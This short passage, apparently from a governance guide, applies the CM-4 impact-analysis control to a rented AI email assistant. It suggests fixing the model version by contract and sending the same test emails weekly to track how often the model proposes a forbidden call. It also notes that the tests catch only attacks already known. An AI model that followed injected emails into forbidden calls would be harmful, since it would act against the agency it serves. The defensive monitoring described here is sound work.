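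CM-4, on impact analysis, requires organizations to analyze changes to a system before making them, but the provider of a rented model may change it on its own schedule. The agency could require a fixed version and advance notice in its contract. To detect unannounced changes, it could also send the assistant the same few hundred test emails every week and measure how often the model proposes a forbidden call. If the rate jumped from 2% to 10%, something had probably changed. A steady rate would be much weaker evidence that nothing had changed, because the emails would test only attacks the office already knew about.
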